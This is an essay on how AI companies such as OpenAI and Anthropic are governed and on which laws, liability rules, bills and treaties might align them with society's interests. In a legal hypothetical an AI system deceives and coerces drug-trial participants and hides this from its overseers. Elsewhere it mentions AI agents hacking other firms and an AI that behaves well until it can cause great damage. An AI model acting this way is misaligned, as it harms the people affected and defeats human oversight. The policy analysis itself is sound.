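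- Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He, OpenAI's president and another director all own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract two months after the agreement with California.

Neither complaint proves that the Foundation has failed. Staff from a dissolved team can continue the same work elsewhere in the company, and a contract can be good for OpenAI even if a director also profits from it. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, a critic of the structure, told Gioino that he doubts the change in the mission statement matters much, because the Foundation must still focus on safety. But the Foundation has few directors who are independent of management, and the personal stakes make that independence more important.

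When OpenAI completed its restructuring, it argued that the nonprofit remained in control and would grow richer as the company succeeded. It promised an initial $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. But a richer nonprofit also loses more if it makes the company slow down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed several other incidents and asked California's governor for stronger safety rules, including independent audits.

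Musk, a co-founder and major early donor of OpenAI, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. His motives were mixed, since he also runs a competing company, but the case forced OpenAI to hand over documents about its executives' investments. Few other private people could afford such a lawsuit, so enforcement now rests mainly with the attorneys general. California's was still investigating OpenAI in July 2026, according to Bracy. Attorneys general can also loosen the terms they enforce, and Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for this if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

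### How Anthropic's trust works

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, and two years later it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains the founders' reasons. The founders thought that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that laws and norms did not yet restrain its developers as they do the developers of other powerful technologies. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially. That belief may be right, but it makes the mission harder to enforce, because almost any profitable decision then counts as helping the mission.

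Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a Class T share, which lets them elect a majority of the board but pays them no money. Anthropic chose the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

The trust's majority has been less secure in practice than the rules suggest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that in early October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty since May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

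The trust was also short of a trustee, because one had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though nothing suggests that he had been lenient towards it. The four who remain are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that this looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

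Outsiders have long disagreed about whether shareholders can overrule the trust. Morley and his colleagues describe a "failsafe" that lets a large majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because the charter appears to protect the trust's shares for as long as the trust wants to keep them.

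Both could be true if the power to overrule the trust is in the trust's own agreement, as loops suspects. By early October 2026, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

### Who controls Anthropic after the flotation?

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that this was the largest flotation on record. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out who has which rights.

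| Holder | Votes | Direct financial rights |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Elects most of the directors | None |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1 per cent on most other matters | None |
| Public shareholders and other Class A holders | 49.9 per cent on those matters | Yes |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
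| Employees (Class E) | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together, these shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, far less than the founders' portion of the votes.

Anthropic justifies founder control by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The founders could refuse to release a profitable but dangerous model without fearing a shareholder revolt. But founder control is common in technology and does not depend on a public mission. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, which can give founders extra votes.

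If the founders cannot reach a majority, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a buyer to replace the directors quickly. The trust's share has no expiry date. Even if an outsider gained control of it, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

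Until then, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. So the trust may be least able to resist the kind of alliance between managers and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price they were worth about $70 billion. The fund will give to charities and may support people who lose their jobs to AI. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that the payout and disclosure rules for private foundations do not apply, because Anthropic owns the fund outright. The fund lets more people share in the company's gains but gives them no say over the risks the company takes.

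The founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares does more to change their incentives. A founder with $20 billion of shares would gain $2 billion from a launch that raised the price by 10 per cent, but only $400 million if he had already given away 80 per cent of them. The special share also lets a founder keep his say after giving away 98 per cent of his stock. But a founder who hopes to do good with the donated shares would still want their price to rise.

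### How would anyone measure a benefit to humanity?

Benefit to humanity, unlike profit, has no agreed measure. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

The public benefit corporation is more useful for allowing directors to consider the public than for requiring them to. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he would run the company badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given weight to the sale's effect on the public, but they could also have accepted the offer and argued that the sale served the public well.

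Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls for goals that are specific, measurable and tied to a date. OpenAI made a promise close to this in 2023, when it said that over four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superhuman AI. Former employees later told Fortune that the research team never received anything like that amount, and OpenAI closed the team in 2024. The precise figure made the failure much easier to see, though it did not make OpenAI keep its promise.

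Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't require an independent check of those reports. Better measures would help with things outsiders can count, such as security breaches or spending on safety, but much less with extinction risk, because a company that runs a 1 per cent risk of causing extinction will usually look just as safe afterwards as one that runs none.

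### Do conflicts end in favour of money?

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, tests whether legal structure strongly affects how AI companies behave by comparing the conduct of three companies with different structures. Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, is an ordinary company. OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", settling any tension in favour of financial interest.

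Her explanation is that these companies must keep raising money because AI costs so much to develop. She notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so its need for money is less pressing than the loss suggests.

Anthropic's contracts with suppliers add to the pressure on it. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, or about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If Anthropic paused development to reduce a risk, its revenue might fall while most of those bills still came due. Suppliers can also enforce their contracts in court far more easily than anyone can enforce its mission.

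Each company has loosened a commitment in the last two years. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, OpenAI reportedly removed its profit caps, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. This supports Lévesque's finding that structure alone does not protect a mission. But the three compete with one another, so comparing them cannot show whether their structures are weak or the competitive pressure is too strong for them. The comparison may also overlook some restraint, since abandoning a public promise attracts attention but a quiet decision against a dangerous product may go unnoticed.

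One clear exception would disprove a claim about every conflict between a company's interests and society's. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership and said this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The decision also weakened possible rivals and suited American policy, so the company's motives are hard to separate.

Lévesque (2026), announcing her findings in *Coming Soon*, predicts that going public will further weaken the incentive to put the mission above profit, though it also gives activist shareholders new ways to exert influence. At Anthropic, those shareholders cannot outvote the founders if the founders agree with each other. They may gain more from the disclosures that securities law requires than from their votes, because a company that misleads investors about its safety work can face lawsuits.

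### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The best evidence against Lévesque's finding is a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and Anthropic would not drop the two it had asked for. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

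The contract was worth less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The designation threatened much more business, because other military contractors might have to stop using Claude. Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars, but kept its position.

The refusal may also have helped Anthropic by attracting customers and researchers who admired it, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. But its leaders could not have counted on that in February, so the refusal is an exception to the claim that companies always put money first. It is weaker evidence that the legal structure works. A public benefit corporation can more easily defend such a sacrifice to shareholders, but the founders already held these views, and nothing suggests that the trust had to pressure them to refuse.

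The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

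The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A developer needs some of that ability to prevent misuse after a sale. The ruling therefore makes it harder for a company to keep promises about how customers use its AI, at least when the customer is the state. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and said the agreement included similar limits.

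Both sides claimed to be protecting the public. The government's best argument is that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful technology. Americans can vote out a president but cannot remove Amodei. However, many people who might face autonomous weapons are foreigners with no vote, and American voters cannot easily judge surveillance that the government keeps secret. Anthropic has no mandate from either group. Its limit on surveillance covered only Americans, although its mission refers to humanity.

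### Freedom from investors is not accountability

Most of these designs protect managers or guardians from investors. Whether that helps society depends on how those people use their freedom and whether anyone can correct them. In an abstract published by LexBlog, Fried and Idan Reiter call the people who hold such power "self-appointed mission guardians" and warn that they can harm both investors and the mission.

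Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman failed and the safety-minded directors left.

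Two failures are not much evidence, especially since both involved a sudden public fight. A guardian who quietly persuaded managers to delay a product would not attract the same attention.

Fried prefers Anthropic's trust because investors can remove trustees who go too far. He thinks this threat keeps the trustees reasonable while leaving them some influence. It also limits how much of the investors' money they can sacrifice. Investors might tolerate a delay that cost them 2 per cent of their money, but they would probably abolish the trust before accepting a loss of 60 per cent, even if a serious risk of catastrophe justified it.

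Removing investors' influence can also leave control with people whose interests are narrower. A founder with most of his wealth in one AI company has more to gain from a risky launch, as a share of his wealth, than a universal owner does. Anthropic's founders may care more about humanity than any fund manager does, but the company's structure would protect them from investors equally well if they did not.

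A company is accountable to society only if someone outside it can find out what it is doing and make it stop. OpenAI comes closer to this than Anthropic in one respect, because an attorney general can enforce the Foundation's charitable duties and the terms of the 2025 agreement. No charity controls Anthropic, and its trust answers to the company and its larger shareholders. The trustees are more independent of management than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, but if they neglected the mission, no public official could enforce it.

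## Which laws and bodies narrow the gap?

A law can restrain a company when the company's own legal structure does not, partly because the law also binds its rivals. But each remedy addresses only some causes of the gap. "Society" here means everyone alive, or all present and future people when the subject is future generations.

### Why judge institutions by the distant future?

Barrett and Schmidt argue that the case for putting the very long term first is stronger for laws and political institutions than for individual choices. Governments control far more money than any donor, and good institutions help with most large problems at once. Institutions also last; the US Constitution, for example, still limits what Americans can decide.

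Some common objections are also weaker when applied to governments. One is that it looks fanatical to pass up saving 100 lives for certain in favor of a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion, even though the gamble saves 1,000 lives on average. A donor to an AI safety group may be making a bet of that kind, but a government has a much better chance of changing the outcome. Another objection is that it seems too demanding to ask people to give up their own projects and neglect their families for distant strangers. Few people mind asking a legislature to be impartial.

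Barrett and Schmidt concede that a person who campaigns to reform a government is still unlikely to succeed, and that a nation may be entitled to favour its own people. The second concession matters more for catastrophic risk, because a government could give full weight to its citizens' descendants and none to anyone else's.

### Four proposals for representing future people

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, blame political short-termism on poor information about the future, weak motivation to care about it, and rules that reward quick results. They propose four reforms:

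- Research institutes inside government would choose their own subjects and report publicly on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy.
- Futures assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly selected citizens would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary.
- Posterity impact statements would describe a bill's effects beyond the usual two to four years. Legislators might even have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.
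- A second house of parliament, also filled mainly by lot, would represent only future people and could block laws. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

They think governments could adopt the first three now, and call the fourth speculative.

The research institutes have the best record. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment opened in 1972 and produced 750 studies. In one survey, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed the office in 1995 despite this record. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and it shaped the country's climate plan. Randomly selected citizens can therefore influence a parliament on a divisive question,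 but abortion law mostly concerns people alive now, so the example is weaker evidence that an assembly would defend the interests of later generations.

The pension scheme is meant to change what legislators personally stand to gain. It would work better for slow problems, such as public debt, than for rare disasters, because legislators who allowed a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would still collect their full pensions 99 times out of 100.

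### What happened to real guardians of the future

In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints, demand documents and challenge projects that threatened the environment, and his office opposed a straw-burning power plant near the Tokaj wine region. In 2012, a new constitution downgraded the post to deputy to a general human rights ombudsman, with fewer staff and less independence, and Fülöp resigned. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, who could delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended.

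John and MacAskill conclude from these two cases that a body with a veto or near-veto is too partisan to survive an election. The Hungarian case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same government was reducing many other checks on its power.

A milder Welsh law, passed in 2015, requires ministers, councils and health boards to set long-term goals and consider future generations when they make decisions. A commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations. They should follow these unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot fine or overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion, and in 2019 the Welsh government rejected it, against the advice of a planning inspector. The first minister cited both its cost and its environmental damage, so the law may have been only part of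 the reason. The same year, a judge refused to hear a challenge brought under the law against a school closure, because the law's duties were too general for an individual to enforce. The commissioner also has little influence over defence, which the British government controls.

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. Each government must submit a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee responds. The committee makes politicians discuss distant problems regularly, but it rarely handles bills and cannot block them. The masks Finland had in storage when Covid-19 arrived came from an emergency stockpiling system rather than from the committee's work. That system dates back to the Cold War, when Finns had an obvious national reason to prepare for a crisis.

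The two bodies that could seriously obstruct a government lost their powers within a few years, and the two that have lasted mostly give advice. Advice can help when ministers lack information, but it helps less when they know about a danger and gain from ignoring it.

All four bodies aimed to make a nation plan further ahead, but none gave foreigners a vote. One of the Welsh law's seven goals is a "globally responsible Wales", but ministers answer only to Welsh voters for how they pursue it. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States spends too little on preventing catastrophes even if only Americans alive today count, so a longer horizon is not always the first thing a country needs.

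### Charging companies for near misses

Ordinary damages cannot make a company take account of a catastrophe it could never pay for. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests that courts charge companies for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when an AI system does a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. These damages would go beyond the victim's loss to cover the catastrophe that might have happened.

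In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. That sum is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

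Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_P is the victim's loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm the company's conduct was expected to cause. The second fraction measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, compared with the average for all compensable injuries. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, the first fraction is 1/100 and the second is 1.

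In the example, the company pays for the whole risk only if the injuries were certain to happen. If the chance was 10 per cent, the company would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating a $2 billion risk. Applying the formula literally corrects this, because C_T falls from $10 million to $1 million and each victim receives $200 million. But the total is then $20 billion, which many companies could not pay, so the original problem returns.

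Weil would also make developers buy insurance, with the required cover rising as their models gained dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead. This would make the company pay for risk from the first day and give a more cautious firm a say in whether to deploy. But in AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that policies now top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. Some states, including California and New York, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so the plan would need further changes in the law.

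### Would juries and near misses do the job?

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, but a legislature cannot override a constitutional limit by statute.

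A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts disagree enormously about such estimates. Weil replies that a regulator needs the same estimate and has to make it before anyone has seen the system fail. He argues that individual juries can be wrong as long as they do not err consistently in one direction.

Weil is answering Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who want lawsuits to fill gaps until the government regulates. They worry that courts will move too slowly and that strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, will discourage innovation. Weil wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. He defends strict liability because it rewards companies for discovering new precautions, whereas a company sued for negligence only has to show that it took the established ones.

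The most serious weakness is that a catastrophe may come without a near miss. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, nobody would have a reason to sue beforehand. Weil accepts that his plan would work badly if developers expected few warnings. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that companies might eliminate the small failures without doing much about the large risk. The last fraction in his formula should discourage this, but nobody yet knows how to make the estimate it depends on.

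Liability is aimed at the right parts of the gap, which are the harm companies do to outsiders and the fact that a company can lose no more than everything it has. But Weil's version would base punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen. There is no precedent for that, so the case for it remains theoretical.

### Liability and approval in the 2026 bills

American states had been moving away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several state bills put more emphasis on transparency after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), California then passed a weaker AI safety law after the technology industry lobbied and liability provisions were traded away.

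In Congress the idea returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. These are the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, puts government evaluators inside companies, and lets the Commerce Secretary block a release | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
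| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Uses independent evaluators and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | No formal Republican sponsor |
| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Draft published in October |
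| Hawley–Murphy bill | Makes developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking | Introduced by 1 October |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three. The other two come from *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

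None of these bills is law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately.

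Approval before release has a large advantage over liability because it does not require survivors to sue, but it depends on the testers' skill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a rule would work only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The paper also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act relies on government testing, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations.

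The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. That could reduce competitive pressure, because a company that slowed down would know that its American rivals, though not necessarily its foreign ones, had to slow down too.

### How treaties make joining pay

A state joins a treaty out of self-interest when

b + t + m > c

Here c is a country's cost of complying, b is the benefit it gets from its own compliance, t is the trade it would lose by staying out, and m is any payment it receives for joining. Suppose that complying costs a country $10 billion and benefits the world by $50 billion, of which the country receives $2 billion. It will not join, because its cost exceeds its benefit. If staying out would also lose it $5 billion in trade and members offer it $4 billion, joining is worth $11 billion to it, so it joins. The other countries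 still gain $44 billion after making the payment.

Under the Montreal Protocol, members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid into a fund for poorer ones. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines trade restrictions with inspection. Members limit their trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and in 1997 American chemical companies supported ratification partly because they feared losing up to $600 million a year in exports. Inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile by July 2023, but they could not guarantee that states had declared everything. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty's investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017.

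These tools change what a state gains without making it care about foreigners. They work less well against a powerful state, because countries that cut off trade with it also hurt themselves.

An agreement on AI would face a harder version of the problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* considers a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. If China accepted the ban while the United States kept restricting its chip supply, it would stay behind and give up some chance of finding algorithms that made up for its shortage of chips. China therefore has little reason to sign unless the trade terms change, or unless its leaders think that unrestrained research could destroy China too. But giving China more chips would make it a stronger competitor if it later broke the agreement. Inspectors would also have to monitor research as well as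 hardware, and algorithms are much easier to hide than missiles.

### Who restrains the regulator?

A regulator has interests of its own and can come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $10 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $500 each. The public would gain three times what the companies lost, but each company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists and almost no citizen would. The agency may also come to depend on those companies for information, and its staff may depend on them for their next jobs.

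Companies can also try to write the rules themselves, and even a company that campaigns for regulation has a reason to prefer rules it can easily meet. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. This is one commentator's reading of a discussion draft.

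An agency can also become too powerful or too cautious. Officials get blamed for accidents they failed to prevent, but seldom for useful products they delayed. Weil thinks American safety rules almost entirely stifled nuclear energy, even though it has proved much safer than coal.

Emergency powers carry the greatest danger of abuse. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. Parliament withdrew those powers in June, but made it easier for the government to declare a similar emergency later. A government that could halt AI models could also use that power to punish a company it disliked. A federal court in California has already found that one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation.

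One response is to divide regulatory power. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress then split the two jobs between separate agencies. The three main AI bills risk combining these jobs again, because they put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. But they leave stronger state laws in force. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their bill "a floor – not a ceiling" and promise due process. With state laws still in force, a captured federal agency could do less damage, though a company would have more regulators to satisfy.

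Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, work best when combined with publicity. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed a surveillance law with expiry dates. It kept renewing one section while the public did not know that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and when the section next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

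A sunset clause is also weak if the person who holds the power can renew it. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have kept one over Iran in force since 1979. An order halting an AI model would be safer if it expired after a few months unless a court or Congress extended it. A sunset clause would suit a testing requirement meant to be permanent less well, because lawmakers would have to renew the requirement after years without an accident, when voters would see the least reason to keep it.
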